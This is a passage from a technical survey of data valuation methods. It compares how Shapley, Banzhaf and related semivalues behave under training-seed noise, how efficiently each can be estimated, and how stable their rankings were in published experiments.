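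Kwon and Zou compared correctly labelled and mislabelled points using 200 data points, with the labels of a random 10 per cent flipped. The 95 per cent confidence bands for the two groups' marginal contributions overlapped at coalition sizes above 150 in all four datasets in the main comparison. The Shapley value puts a quarter of its weight on these sizes, which dilutes the difference between the groups.

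Giving more weight to small coalitions also helped to find the mislabelled points. On 15 datasets, the average F1 score was 0.458 for Beta(16,1), 0.411 for Shapley, 0.228 for Beta(1,16) and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Using only the marginal contribution to a single other point gave 0.442, so the smallest coalitions alone were not best. Kwon and Zou attributed this to training often failing with so few examples.

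The best weights also depended on the task. When Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued points from the full dataset one by one, the Shapley value did slightly better than Beta(16,1). They explain that removal starts from the full set, where contributions to large coalitions matter.

*Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) favors smaller coalitions even more strongly. It defines δ-Shapley, which uses only a range of small to medium coalition sizes because a single point has little effect in a large coalition. In the paper's experiments, δ-Shapley did as well as the Shapley value. δ-Shapley is a semivalue only in the wide sense, because it gives some sizes no weight, while a mixture that gives weight to any intermediate size gives some weight to every size.

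Kwon and Zou's results don't measure seed noise, because their training was deterministic. They also sampled coalitions until ten parallel estimates nearly agreed, which kept sampling error small. A model trained on eight points might have a clear signal on average but still vary greatly between seeds. In Li and Yu's tests with random training, Banzhaf rankings were more consistent than Beta(16,1) rankings on 19 of 20 datasets, though the two values also used different estimation methods.

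### Kronecker noise

In Li and Yu's model of seed noise, the error in a coalition's utility is a product of one random factor per player, each with mean zero. With $\varepsilon_{i,1}$ for player $i$'s factor when absent and $\varepsilon_{i,2}$ for its factor when present,

$$\varepsilon(S)=\prod_{i\notin S}\varepsilon_{i,1}\prod_{i\in S}\varepsilon_{i,2}.$$

The pairs are independent between players, and all have the same covariance matrix

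$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_{11}&\Sigma_{12}\\ \Sigma_{12}&\Sigma_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entries $\Sigma_{11}$, $\Sigma_{22}$ and $\Sigma_{12}$ of $\Sigma$ are the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the previous section. The covariance between the errors of two coalitions is a product with one factor for each player: $\Sigma_{11}$ if the player is in neither coalition, $\Sigma_{22}$ if it is in both, and $\Sigma_{12}$ if it is in only one. The covariance matrix for all $2^n$ coalitions is therefore the Kronecker product of $n$ copies of $\Sigma$, which gives the model its name. With ten players, these three numbers determine all 524,800 variances and covariances.

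Li and Yu then look for the semivalue with the smallest worst-case entropy. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the bell curve has the highest entropy:

$$\frac n2(1+\ln 2\pi)+\frac12\ln\det\operatorname{Cov}(\phi).$$

Only the determinant depends on the semivalue. The lists of values from many repeats of the study would form a cloud, and the determinant measures its volume, so the most robust semivalue has the smallest cloud.

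The product form makes the answer easy to understand. For a weighted Banzhaf value, the error in player $i$'s value is

$$\phi(i;\varepsilon)=(\varepsilon_{i,2}-\varepsilon_{i,1})\prod_{j\ne i}\big[(1-w)\varepsilon_{j,1}+w\,\varepsilon_{j,2}\big].$$

Each bracket is a weighted average of two noisy numbers, with variance

$$v(w)=(1-w)^2\Sigma_{11}+2w(1-w)\Sigma_{12}+w^2\Sigma_{22}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the formula from the previous section, which in this notation is $w^*=(\Sigma_{11}-\Sigma_{12})/(\Sigma_{11}+\Sigma_{22}-2\Sigma_{12})$. At $w^*$ the errors in different players' values are also uncorrelated. Li and Yu prove that no other semivalue in the strict sense has a smaller determinant, and that $w^*$ is the only best choice when there are four or more players. The condition that $\Sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances keeps $w^*$ between 0 and 1.

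Entropy concerns all the values together, while a ranking depends on the gaps between them. The two goals agree here. Under this noise model, the variance of the gap between two weighted Banzhaf values is

$$2\,(\Sigma_{11}\Sigma_{22}-\Sigma_{12}^2)\,v(w)^{n-2},$$

which is also smallest at $w^*$.

### An example with noisier small coalitions

Take the noise from the previous section's example, $\Sigma_{11}=1.5$, $\Sigma_{22}=0.5$ and $\Sigma_{12}=0$, with four players. Each added player replaces a factor of 1.5 in the noise variance with a factor of 0.5, so the variance falls to a third:

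| Coalition size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 5.06 | 1.69 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The best inclusion probability for this noise is $w=0.75$. When errors are independent, the most precise average weights each measurement in inverse proportion to its variance. Here each added player cuts the variance to a third, so it should triple the coalition's weight. In a weighted Banzhaf value, each added player multiplies the weight by $w/(1-w)$, which equals 3 at $w=0.75$. The best $w$ is therefore higher when small coalitions are noisier, which gives large coalitions more weight. If the two variances are swapped, the best $w$ is 0.25.

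The gap between two players' values then has these standard deviations:

| Value | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, $w=0.75$ | 0.46 |
| Banzhaf | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 |
| Shapley | 0.69 |

The Shapley value does worst because it gives a lot of weight to the few smallest coalitions, which are the noisiest. The variances in $\Sigma$ are far too large for an accuracy score, but multiplying all three by the same number leaves $w^*$ unchanged.

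Positive covariance moves $w^*$ further from 1/2. With $\Sigma_{12}=0.25$, $w^*$ rises from 0.75 to 0.83. This happens because a noisy measurement adds less information when it shares part of its error with a more precise one.

Changing $w$ also changes the values, even without noise. In the four-environment example, B's value rises from 0.10 at $w=0.5$ to 0.225 at $w=0.75$, while A's stays at 0.10. A developer who raised $w$ only to reduce noise would also move B ahead of A.

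### How well the fitted model predicted the best weights

Li and Yu first tested the formula on synthetic noise. They computed exact utilities for ten training points from the spambase dataset, added Kronecker noise, and compared the resulting rankings with those from the exact utilities. They set the two variances to 1.5 and 0.5, then swapped them, and varied the covariance. The formula predicted well which value would be most robust, and this was not always the ordinary Banzhaf value.

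Li and Yu then tested real seed noise, again with ten training points, from the iris and phoneme datasets. They trained logistic regression models with different seeds, estimated the covariances between coalitions of different sizes, and fitted the matrix $\Sigma$ to these estimates. The predicted inclusion probabilities were 0.5255 for iris and 0.5341 for phoneme. They compared the weighted Banzhaf values at these probabilities with 21 others, whose probabilities were spaced 0.05 apart, and with four Beta Shapley values. The values at the predicted probabilities gave the most consistent rankings and the smallest variance on both datasets.

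This only weakly supports the model, because both predictions are close to 1/2. They show that the formula can predict a $w$ near 1/2 when the ordinary Banzhaf value is nearly optimal. They hardly test whether it predicts the right $w$ when the best choice is far from 1/2, which was tested only with artificial noise.

The fit also required 180,224 evaluations for just ten data points. Li and Yu drew 128 random sequences that build up from no points to all ten, and evaluated each of the 11 coalitions in a sequence with 128 seeds. The same procedure for 1,000 points would take about 16.4 million evaluations, while their study of 1,000-point datasets used 400,000 for each estimated set of values. For ten training environments, the original procedure would require more than 160,000 reinforcement learning runs.

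The model is also harder to believe with many players. In Li and Yu's larger experiment, with 1,000 phoneme points, the most consistent weighted Banzhaf value had $w=0.85$. If errors were independent between coalitions, the formula would give this weight only if each added point divided the noise variance by 5.7, which is impossible over 1,000 points. The model can produce 0.85 with a believable range of variances only if coalitions that differ by one point have almost identical errors. Reusing a seed across coalitions might create this correlation, but independent runs would not. Li and Yu acknowledge that the noise at this size is more complicated than their model and that they could test fitted noise only on simple utilities.

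### Choosing the weights from data

Signal and noise can be combined in one rule if the errors are independent between coalitions. Let $\delta_s$ be the average change in utility when player $i$ replaces player $j$ in coalitions with $s$ others, and let $v_s$ be the noise variance of each run being compared. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the gap between the players lies the most standard deviations from zero when the weight on each coalition is

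$$q_s\propto\frac{\delta_s}{v_s}.$$

If the signal and the noise are the same at every coalition size, the best choice is the Banzhaf value. If the signal halves with each added player and the noise stays constant, the best $w$ is 1/3. If the noise variance also falls to a third of its previous value with each added player, the weight should grow by a factor of 1.5 per player, which gives $w=0.6$.

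A developer can't apply this rule directly, because it requires the differences $\delta_s$, which the study is meant to estimate. These differences also vary from pair to pair, so no single set of weights is best for a whole ranking. If the order of two players reverses as coalition size changes, as it does for A and B, the rule gives both positive and negative weights, but a semivalue in the strict sense has no negative weights.

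Another approach is to try several weightings and keep the one that performs best. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) does this for feature attribution, where the players are a model's inputs instead of its training data. If the candidates include the Shapley value, the chosen weighting can't do worse than Shapley on the measure used to choose it. *FW-Shapley* (2025) leaves the two Beta Shapley parameters adjustable, but restricts their range because very high settings put too much weight on a few coalition sizes. For data valuation, *One Sample Fits All* (Li, 2024) reduces the computation such comparisons need by using one sample of coalitions to approximate the values under every weighting.

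The performance measure still has to match the purpose. On the 1,000 phoneme points, $w=0.85$ gave the most consistent rankings, but $w=0.05$ was best at finding mislabelled points. A developer who chose $w$ by repeating the study and checking whether the rankings agreed would have picked a value that was poor at finding mislabelled points.

In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) question whether changing the weights is enough for selecting data. They look for the order of data points that gives the highest average utility as points are added one at a time. They show that ranking by Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta Shapley values amounts to approximating the utility by a sum of fixed scores. This approximation gets worse as returns diminish more sharply, because a point's contribution then depends on which points are already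 in the set. Their exact solution avoids this but requires the utility of every coalition, so they also propose an approximation that takes less computation.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, make a similar objection. Two near-duplicates can both have high values, although the second adds little once the first is in the set. Their method computes separate Shapley values for each test question and favours data that help with questions the selected data don't yet cover. They also tried other semivalues in this method, but the Shapley value did best overall. Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) did well when only a small share of the data was selected, and Beta(1,16) did poorly.

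Tian and colleagues explain that a value dominated by small coalitions is suited to selecting a small set. Their comparison provides little evidence about seed noise because they turned off data shuffling and dropout, two common sources of randomness, when they trained the language model BERT.

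## Estimating the values from a limited number of training runs

With 20 players, computing a semivalue exactly would take about a million training runs. Developers who can do only hundreds or thousands train on a sample of coalitions and estimate the values from the results. The estimation method often matters more than the choice between the Shapley and Banzhaf values, because some methods use each run to estimate the values of only one or two players, while others use it for all of them.

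### Permutation sampling for the Shapley value

Permutation sampling uses the description of the Shapley value as an average over random orders of arrival:

1. Put the players in a random order.
2. Train on the first player, then on the first two, and so on up to all $n$.
3. Credit each player with the change in utility when it joined.
4. Repeat with new orders, and average each player's credits.

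Each order takes $n$ training runs if an untrained model represents the empty coalition. The credits in one order add up to $U(N)-U(\varnothing)$, so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly. Each run contributes to the credits of at most two players, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next.

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a developer wants all the estimates to be within $\varepsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2n/\delta)$ orders are enough. The number of training runs is therefore $O\big(\tfrac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\tfrac n\delta\big)$, where $O$ leaves out constant factors.

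### Maximum sample reuse for the Banzhaf value

The simple Monte Carlo method averages a player's marginal contributions to randomly drawn coalitions. Wang and Jia show that it also needs $O\big(\tfrac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\tfrac n\delta\big)$ runs, because each pair of runs serves only one player. Their alternative, *maximum sample reuse*, works as follows:

1. For each run, flip a fair coin for every player, and train on the players whose coins land heads.
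2. Measure the utility of the trained model.
3. For each player, subtract the mean utility of the runs without it from the mean utility of the runs with it.

If $m_i$ of the $M$ sampled coalitions $S_1,\dots,S_M$ contain player $i$, the estimate is

$$\widehat\phi(i)=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k:\,i\in S_k}U(S_k)-\frac{1}{M-m_i}\sum_{k:\,i\notin S_k}U(S_k).$$

The comparison is fair because every other player is equally likely to be present in both groups. Every run helps estimate every player's value, so the bound falls to $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\tfrac n\delta\big)$. At $\delta=0.05$, going from 20 players to 2,000 less than doubles the bound. If the developer instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole list of errors, both bounds are $n$ times larger. Wang and Jia also prove that any method needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ runs, so a method that needs fewer runs than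 theirs might exist.

In the four-environment example, the simple method used 24 runs to estimate only B's Banzhaf value, with a standard deviation of 0.05, excluding seed noise. With sample reuse, the same 24 runs would estimate all four values, each with a standard deviation of about 0.054.

### The Banzhaf value as a main effect

Statisticians have long used the same calculation in *two-level factorial experiments*, where each factor is on or off. With $n$ factors, a full factorial experiment tries all $2^n$ combinations. The *main effect* of a factor is the mean result with the factor on minus the mean result with it off. If the factors are players and the result is the utility, the main effect is the Banzhaf value. Maximum sample reuse estimates it from a random sample of the combinations.

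The developer could also use a fixed, balanced selection of coalitions, but this can bias the estimates. Suppose the developer trains only on the eight coalitions with an even number of environments, so that each environment is present in half the runs. Without seed noise, the estimates for B, C and D are correct at 0.10, but the estimate for A is 0.20 instead of 0.10. B, C and D appear together only in the run that also contains A, so the estimate for A includes their joint effect. Repeating these eight runs would never correct the error, but if coalitions are drawn at random, such errors shrink with more runs.

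Regression can also give the main effects. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) record each player as $+\tfrac12$ if present and $-\tfrac12$ if absent, then fit a weighted sum of these entries to the utility by minimizing the total squared error over all $2^n$ coalitions. They prove that the best weights are the Banzhaf values. This holds even if the utility is far from a simple sum, because the players' entries are uncorrelated across all coalitions, so each player's weight can be calculated without the other players' entries.

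This connects the Banzhaf value to *datamodels*, which are functions, usually linear, that predict a trained model's output from which data points were in its training set. If each point is included independently with probability 1/2, and the fit does not shrink the coefficients towards zero, the coefficients of a linear datamodel estimate the Banzhaf values. If the probability is instead $w$, they estimate the weighted Banzhaf values for that $w$. If every training set contains exactly half the points, the regression can determine only the differences between the points' values, which is enough to rank the points.

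### Reuse for other semivalues

Wang and Jia argued that only the Banzhaf value allowed efficient reuse. They said that for any other semivalue, no way of sampling coalitions makes the value equal to the mean utility of coalitions with the player minus the mean utility of those without it.

Li and Yu showed that this is wrong for weighted Banzhaf values. Their method replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads with probability $w$ and leaves the other steps unchanged. The coins are still independent, so whether a player is present is unrelated to which others are present, and the difference between the two means is the weighted Banzhaf value. They prove that the number of runs grows at the same rate as in Wang and Jia's Euclidean bound. In a test with 16 data points and $w=0.8$, their estimates approached the exact values much faster than estimates from two methods that use each pair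 of runs for a single player.

The Shapley value averages over all inclusion probabilities, so the simple difference between means doesn't estimate it correctly. Suppose the developer draws $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run and then includes each player independently with probability $w$. Player $j$ raises the utility from 0 to 1, and player $i$ has no effect. Runs that contain $i$ tend to have a higher $w$, so $j$ is present in two-thirds of them but in only one-third of the runs without $i$. The difference between the means would give $i$ a value of 1/3, although its Shapley value is zero.

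The solution is to weight each run by the size of its coalition. In the general form that Witter and colleagues use, a run on a coalition $S$ of size $s$, drawn with probability $D(S)$, counts towards player $i$ with weight

$$\frac{p_{s-1}}{D(S)}\ \text{ if } i \text{ is present},\qquad -\frac{p_s}{D(S)}\ \text{ if } i \text{ is absent}.$$

Averaging the weighted utilities gives an unbiased estimate of any semivalue. Wang and Jia had considered such weights for coalitions drawn by fair coin flips, but rejected them as numerically unstable. With 20 players, a run on a single player would almost never occur, but its weight for the Shapley value would be about 52,000. Drawing small and large coalitions more often avoids such extreme weights.

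### The price of reuse and the regression correction

Witter and colleagues describe the drawback of reuse as a trade-off. The simple method compares two coalitions that differ by one player, so its sampling error depends on the size of the marginal contributions. Reuse compares unrelated coalitions, so its error depends on the size of the utilities themselves, which are usually much larger. Wang and Jia subtract one group's mean from the other's, which removes any constant part of the utility, but the other players' effects still add variation.

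Environment A is an example of this drawback. Without seed noise, a single pair of runs gives its exact value, but when runs are reused, the estimate also depends on how often B, C and D happened to occur together in the runs with A and in the runs without it. With $M$ runs, the sampling variance of the estimate is about $0.07/M$.

Witter and colleagues reduce this variation by first predicting the utilities. They fit a function $f$ to the sampled runs, choosing a kind of function whose values are easy to compute exactly, such as a linear function or a set of decision trees. Because semivalues are linear,

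$$\phi(i;U)=\phi(i;f)+\phi(i;U-f),$$

so they compute the first term exactly and use sample reuse only for the second. The sampling error then depends on how far $f$ is from the utility. In the environment example, a linear $f$ would cut the variance from $0.07/M$ to about $0.04/M$ once there are many runs. A function that also captured the joint effect of B, C and D would remove it.

Using the same runs to fit the function and to correct it can bias the estimates. Witter and colleagues therefore split the runs into ten parts and use each part to correct a function fitted on the other nine.

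They tested the method on feature attribution, which requires no retraining. With $40n$ evaluations per set of Shapley values, the decision-tree version had an average error of

- one-eleventh that of permutation sampling;
- 1/6.5 that of Kernel SHAP, the most popular regression method;
- 1/3.4 that of Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method.

The error here is the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and true values, divided by the sum of the squared true values. Across 12 semivalues on datasets with at least 30 features, the average error was 390 times lower than the best earlier method's. That comparison used random forests, which suit a tree-based fit because they consist of decision trees. With neural networks on smaller datasets, the factor was 243.

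These gains may not carry over to training data. With few evaluations, the decision-tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP, and even $40n$ evaluations would mean 800 training runs for 20 players. The correction also reduces only sampling error. A fitted function can't predict independent seed noise, because that noise is unrelated to which players are present.

### Kernel Banzhaf under noisy utilities

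Liu and colleagues turned their regression into an estimation method called Kernel Banzhaf:

1. Draw a random coalition, giving every coalition the same chance.
2. Evaluate the utility of this coalition and of the opposite one, which contains exactly the players left out of the first.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Fit the regression to the sampled coalitions by least squares.

Pairing opposite coalitions helps because any constant part of the utility cancels within each pair. The error guarantee depends on how far the utility is from a sum of separate player effects. The number of evaluations needed grows only slightly faster than $n$.

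Liu and colleagues tested the method on feature attribution with eight datasets and $20n$ evaluations. These are the median errors, on the same relative scale as before, for the datasets with the fewest and the most features:

| Dataset | Simple Monte Carlo | Maximum sample reuse | Kernel Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 8 features | 0.0173 | 0.0368 | 0.0006 |
| TUANDROMD, 241 features | 0.0155 | 0.0553 | 0.0012 |

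Simple Monte Carlo had a lower median error than sample reuse on all eight datasets, but reuse was clearly better in Wang and Jia's test with ten synthetic data points. The results probably differ because the utilities in the feature tests were close to plain sums. If the utility were exactly a sum, sample reuse would have an expected error of nearly 0.05 with this budget, close to what Liu and colleagues found, while simple Monte Carlo and Kernel Banzhaf would have no error. The tests therefore favour both methods over reuse more than a study with strong joint effects would.

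Liu and colleagues compared the methods with Gaussian noise added to every evaluation. Simple Monte Carlo was the least accurate. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate at low noise, but sample reuse was as accurate at high noise, where most of the error comes from the noise, which neither method can predict.

Simple Monte Carlo estimates are noisy mainly because the method divides the runs among the players. With $M$ runs in total, each player gets only $M/n$, so the noise variance of its value is $4n\sigma^2/M$, compared with $4\sigma^2/M$ for sample reuse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from subtracting one noisy score from another, but this has a smaller effect.

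### Finding a few influential players

If only a few players matter, a developer may need fewer runs than there are players. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this case in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. It estimates the *Average Marginal Effect*, a player's average marginal contribution when the inclusion probability varies from run to run. Like the Shapley value, the Average Marginal Effect is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values.

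For each run, the method draws an inclusion probability $p$ from a short list, includes each player with that probability, and trains one model. It records $1/p$ for each player included and $-1/(1-p)$ for each player left out, up to a common scale. A player's entries average to zero at every $p$, which prevents the error that gave a useless player a value of 1/3 above.

The method then fits a LASSO regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. If only $k$ of the $n$ players have an effect, $O(k\log n)$ runs are enough for a given accuracy. For the Shapley value, Lin and colleagues must exclude inclusion probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where the entries become extremely large, and they prove a bound on the resulting error.

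Lin and colleagues tested the method on poisoned training data. In one attack, training on images with a small red square and a false label made the model misclassify other images with the square. The task was to find the poisoned training data from one misclassified test image. To limit false alarms, they gave every real player a dummy counterpart, called a *knockoff*, drawn in the same way but with no effect on training. They selected only players whose coefficients clearly exceeded those of their knockoffs.

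| Test | Players | Poisoned players | Models trained (approx.) | Share of selected players that were poisoned | Share of poisoned players found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs, images | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, images | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| EMNIST, users | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, web sources | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |

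In the ImageNet test, Lin and colleagues saved time by fine-tuning an existing model on each subset instead of training from scratch. Doing the same on CIFAR10 let them use about 18,700 models, and the share of poisoned images they found rose to 87.1 per cent.

Grouping the players further reduced the number of training runs needed. In a test on product reviews from 300,000 users, Lin and colleagues grouped the users into 300 blocks and looked first for suspicious blocks, then for suspicious users within them. After training 1,500 models, they had found about 60 per cent of the poisoned users with almost no false alarms, while the ungrouped method had not yet detected any.

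These results concern rare players with very large effects, since the attacks moved the score for the wrong label from near zero to near one. Weak effects are harder to find because, even if every other player has no effect, seed noise gives a Banzhaf estimate a standard deviation of $2\sigma/\sqrt M$. Knowing that few players matter doesn't change this.

### The values compared at an equal number of runs

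Suppose a developer can do at most $M$ training runs and wants to know which of two players has the higher value. If the runs have independent seed noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and we ignore sampling error, the variance of the estimated gap between the two values depends on how many runs help to tell the players apart.

**Banzhaf with reuse.** Only the runs that contain exactly one of the two players matter, because the others cancel. About $M/4$ runs contain the first player but not the second, and another $M/4$ the reverse. The gap is the difference between the two groups' means, so its variance is

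$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M/4}+\frac{\sigma^2}{M/4}=\frac{8\sigma^2}{M}.$$

**Leave-one-out.** The full coalition's score cancels from the gap between two players' values, so the developer can use all $M$ runs on the $n$ coalitions that each lack one player. Each of these coalitions gets $M/n$ runs, and the estimated gap has variance $2n\sigma^2/M$.

Estimating Shapley values by permutations takes about $n$ runs per order, so a budget of $M$ runs covers about $M/n$ orders. In each order, the difference between two players' marginal contributions usually involves four runs, so the variance of the estimated difference is about $4n\sigma^2/M$. The actual variance is slightly higher because two players who are adjacent in an order share a run.

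**Shapley with reuse.** The Shapley gap gives equal weight to each coalition size $s$ from 1 to $n-1$. At each size, the developer can compare the runs that contain only the first player with those that contain only the second. Of the $M_s$ runs at size $s$, each group makes up a fraction $s(n-s)/[n(n-1)]$. Adding up the variances over all sizes gives

$$\frac{2n\sigma^2}{n-1}\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{M_s\,s(n-s)}.$$

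This is smallest when $M_s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(n-s)}$, which gives the smallest and largest coalitions the most runs. The variance is then

$$\frac{2n}{n-1}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\right)^{2}\frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

As $n$ grows, the sum approaches $\pi$ and the variance approaches $2\pi^2\sigma^2/M$, or about $19.7\,\sigma^2/M$. Witter and colleagues' general rule for drawing coalitions gives the same proportions for the Shapley value, although they chose the rule to reduce sampling error.

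The table gives the variance of the gap in units of $\sigma^2/M$:

| Players | Banzhaf with reuse | Shapley with reuse | Leave-one-out | Shapley by permutations (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | 8 | 10.1 | 16 | 32 |
| 20 | 8 | 13.0 | 40 | 80 |
| 100 | 8 | 16.4 | 200 | 400 |

With eight players, 200 runs and $\sigma=0.05$, the standard deviations are 0.010, 0.011, 0.014 and 0.020. With four players, the Shapley value does slightly better than the Banzhaf value because, when fair coin flips choose the coalitions, one run in eight uses the empty or the full coalition, and those runs can't distinguish any two players. Leaving out those two coalitions reduces the Banzhaf figure from 8 to 7.

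The Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value grows exponentially with the number of players when measured by safety margin, but stays below a factor of 1.6 when measured by standard deviation at an equal number of runs. With 20 players, its safety margin is 39 times larger, but its standard deviation is only 1.3 times smaller.

The difference arises because the safety margin treats every coalition as if the developer trained it once. The 20 single-player coalitions would then get only 20 of a million runs, although they carry one-nineteenth of the weight in a Shapley gap. A developer who chooses the coalitions can train the important ones more often. With 1,000 runs, the best allocation gives about 92 to these 20 coalitions.

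Most of the practical gain comes from reuse. With 20 players, replacing permutation sampling with reuse cuts the variance of a Shapley gap by a factor of about six, and switching from Shapley to Banzhaf cuts it by a further factor of 1.6. For a weighted Banzhaf value with reuse, moving the inclusion probability $w$ away from 0.5 increases the variance. The variance is $2\sigma^2/[w(1-w)M]$, which is $8\sigma^2/M$ at $w=0.5$, $10.7\,\sigma^2/M$ at $w=0.75$ and $22.2\,\sigma^2/M$ at $w=0.9$.

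This comparison leaves out two things that could change the best choice. The true gap between two players can be larger under one value than under another, as it is for A and B. Sampling error also differs between methods, and leave-one-out has none.

Changing how runs are divided among coalition sizes can also reduce sampling error. appliedAI, a German organisation with a software library for data valuation, describes a method that gives each coalition size a number of runs proportional to the standard deviation of the marginal contributions at that size. This standard deviation is unknown in advance, so the method uses a formula that gives more runs to small coalitions. The method's Shapley estimates varied less than those from permutation sampling, but appliedAI notes that the method's developers didn't test whether the rankings were more stable.

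### One run per coalition or several

When training runs are reused across players, each player's value is an average over many runs, so seed noise averages out even if every run uses a different coalition. The values can therefore be estimated without accurately measuring the average utility of any single coalition, which, as Wang and Jia point out, requires training on it several times.

Suppose the developer trains each randomly drawn coalition with $R$ seeds, for $M$ runs in total. Let $\eta^2$ be the variance of the true utility between coalitions, leaving out the effect of the player under valuation. The variance of that player's estimated Banzhaf value is then about

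$$\frac{4}{M}\left(R\,\eta^2+\sigma^2\right).$$

Because the total number of runs is fixed, the seed-noise term doesn't depend on $R$, but the sampling term grows with $R$ since using more seeds per coalition means sampling fewer coalitions. One seed per coalition is therefore best, however large $\sigma$ is.

For example, suppose the developer has A, B, C and D along with 16 environments that have no effect, which makes too many coalitions to train them all. For A, $\eta^2=0.0175$, and $\sigma$ is again 0.05. With 120 runs, training one seed on each of 120 coalitions gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.026. Training five seeds on each of 24 coalitions gives 0.055, and the developer would need 540 runs at five seeds per coalition to reach 0.026.

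Repeating coalitions makes sense when there are few enough players to train every coalition. With players A, B, C and D, 16 runs cover all the coalitions and leave no error from sampling coalitions, so any further runs should repeat the whole set with new seeds. For the Shapley value, some repeats are also unavoidable because there are few single-player coalitions.

In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and train each distinct coalition only once, even if their sampling method draws it many times. This saves a lot of computation in their setting, where the utility depends only on the training data. When training is random, reusing a stored score repeats the same error, while a new run would help average it out.

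Training on the same coalition with different seeds is essential only for measuring $\sigma$. Two such runs differ only because of noise, so their difference has variance $2\sigma^2$. Ten pairs of runs estimate $\sigma$ to within about 22 per cent. If the pairs cover small, medium and large coalitions, they also give a rough check on whether the noise depends on coalition size. Regression residuals are a poor substitute because they also include joint effects. In the example, a linear fit leaves residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than twice the true $\sigma$ of 0.05.

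## What experiments with supervised learning found

In tests on image and tabular classifiers, Banzhaf rankings usually changed less from run to run than Shapley rankings, but they were not consistently better at picking out bad data. The results also depend on the estimation method and the utility, and someone could choose either one to help hide a harmful data source.

### Rank agreement on CIFAR-10

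Wang and Jia ran their main test on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving a tenth of the images wrong labels. They used 50,000 coalitions, counting repeats, for each type of value, and trained a small neural network five times on each coalition with different seeds. They compared the resulting five sets of values on 20 images, five of them mislabelled. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

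| Value | Estimation method | Average agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | exact formula | 0.001 |
| Shapley | permutation sampling | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | maximum sample reuse | 0.856 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley were no better at identifying the extremes. Fewer than 10 per cent of the images in the top 5 per cent stayed there in all five runs, and the same was true of the top half.

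The five runs used the same coalitions, so they also shared the same sampling error, and a shared error makes rankings agree. Suppose every image had exactly the same true Banzhaf value. The estimates would still differ, because each image happened to appear alongside different companions. As before, let $\eta^2$ be the variance of the true utility between coalitions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the seed noise. The correlation between two runs would then be about

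$$\frac{\eta^2}{\eta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

A ranking that consisted entirely of sampling error would therefore reach an agreement of 0.86 if $\eta$ were about 2.5 times $\sigma$. Drawing new coalitions for each run would have lowered the agreement from 0.86 to about 0.71 if $\eta$ were equal to $\sigma$, and to about 0.28 if $\eta$ were twice $\sigma$. Sharing coalitions between runs did not raise the agreement for leave-one-out, which has no sampling error.

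The estimation methods also differed. With 2,000 images, seed noise had about 1,000 times as much variance in a Shapley gap estimated by permutation sampling as in a Banzhaf gap estimated by sample reuse. That is enough by itself to bring the agreement close to zero. Banzhaf values from the simple Monte Carlo method would have been even noisier than the Shapley values from permutation sampling, while sample reuse would have cut the variance of the Shapley gaps by a factor of about 400. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the result depends on the estimation methods, and they chose the best-known one for each value. Their test is good evidence for Banzhaf values with sample reuse over Shapley values with permutation sampling, but weak evidence about the two values apart from how they are estimated.

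In a second test, they varied the noise by averaging each coalition's score over $k$ training runs, using 200 points from the CPU dataset and 500 from CIFAR-10. They compared each ranking with a reference ranking that used 50 runs. The Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable, and its advantage grew as the noise increased. They estimated each value from 2,000 coalitions, which for the Shapley value is only four random orders of the 500 images. The reference rankings were also estimates, since averaging 50 runs per coalition removes most of the seed noise but none of the error from sampling coalitions.

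The simulation with ten synthetic points, described earlier, avoids these problems because Wang and Jia computed every value exactly. Banzhaf also led there, as the theory predicts. With one score for each of the 1,024 coalitions, and two points that differ equally at every coalition size, the gap between the points, measured in standard deviations, is 2.7 times as large under Banzhaf as under Shapley. Allocating the same number of runs optimally would reduce this factor to about 1.2.

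Unstable rankings help someone who wants to hide a harmful source. If the rankings from two runs have almost nothing in common, a low score proves little, and the source's owner can ask for a rerun and expect a better one. If runs reuse the same coalitions, a dishonest valuator could instead try many lists of coalitions, keep one whose sampling error raises the source's score, and invite others to check the result with new seeds. The source would tend to keep its good score until somebody drew new coalitions.

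### Stable rankings can still miss bad data

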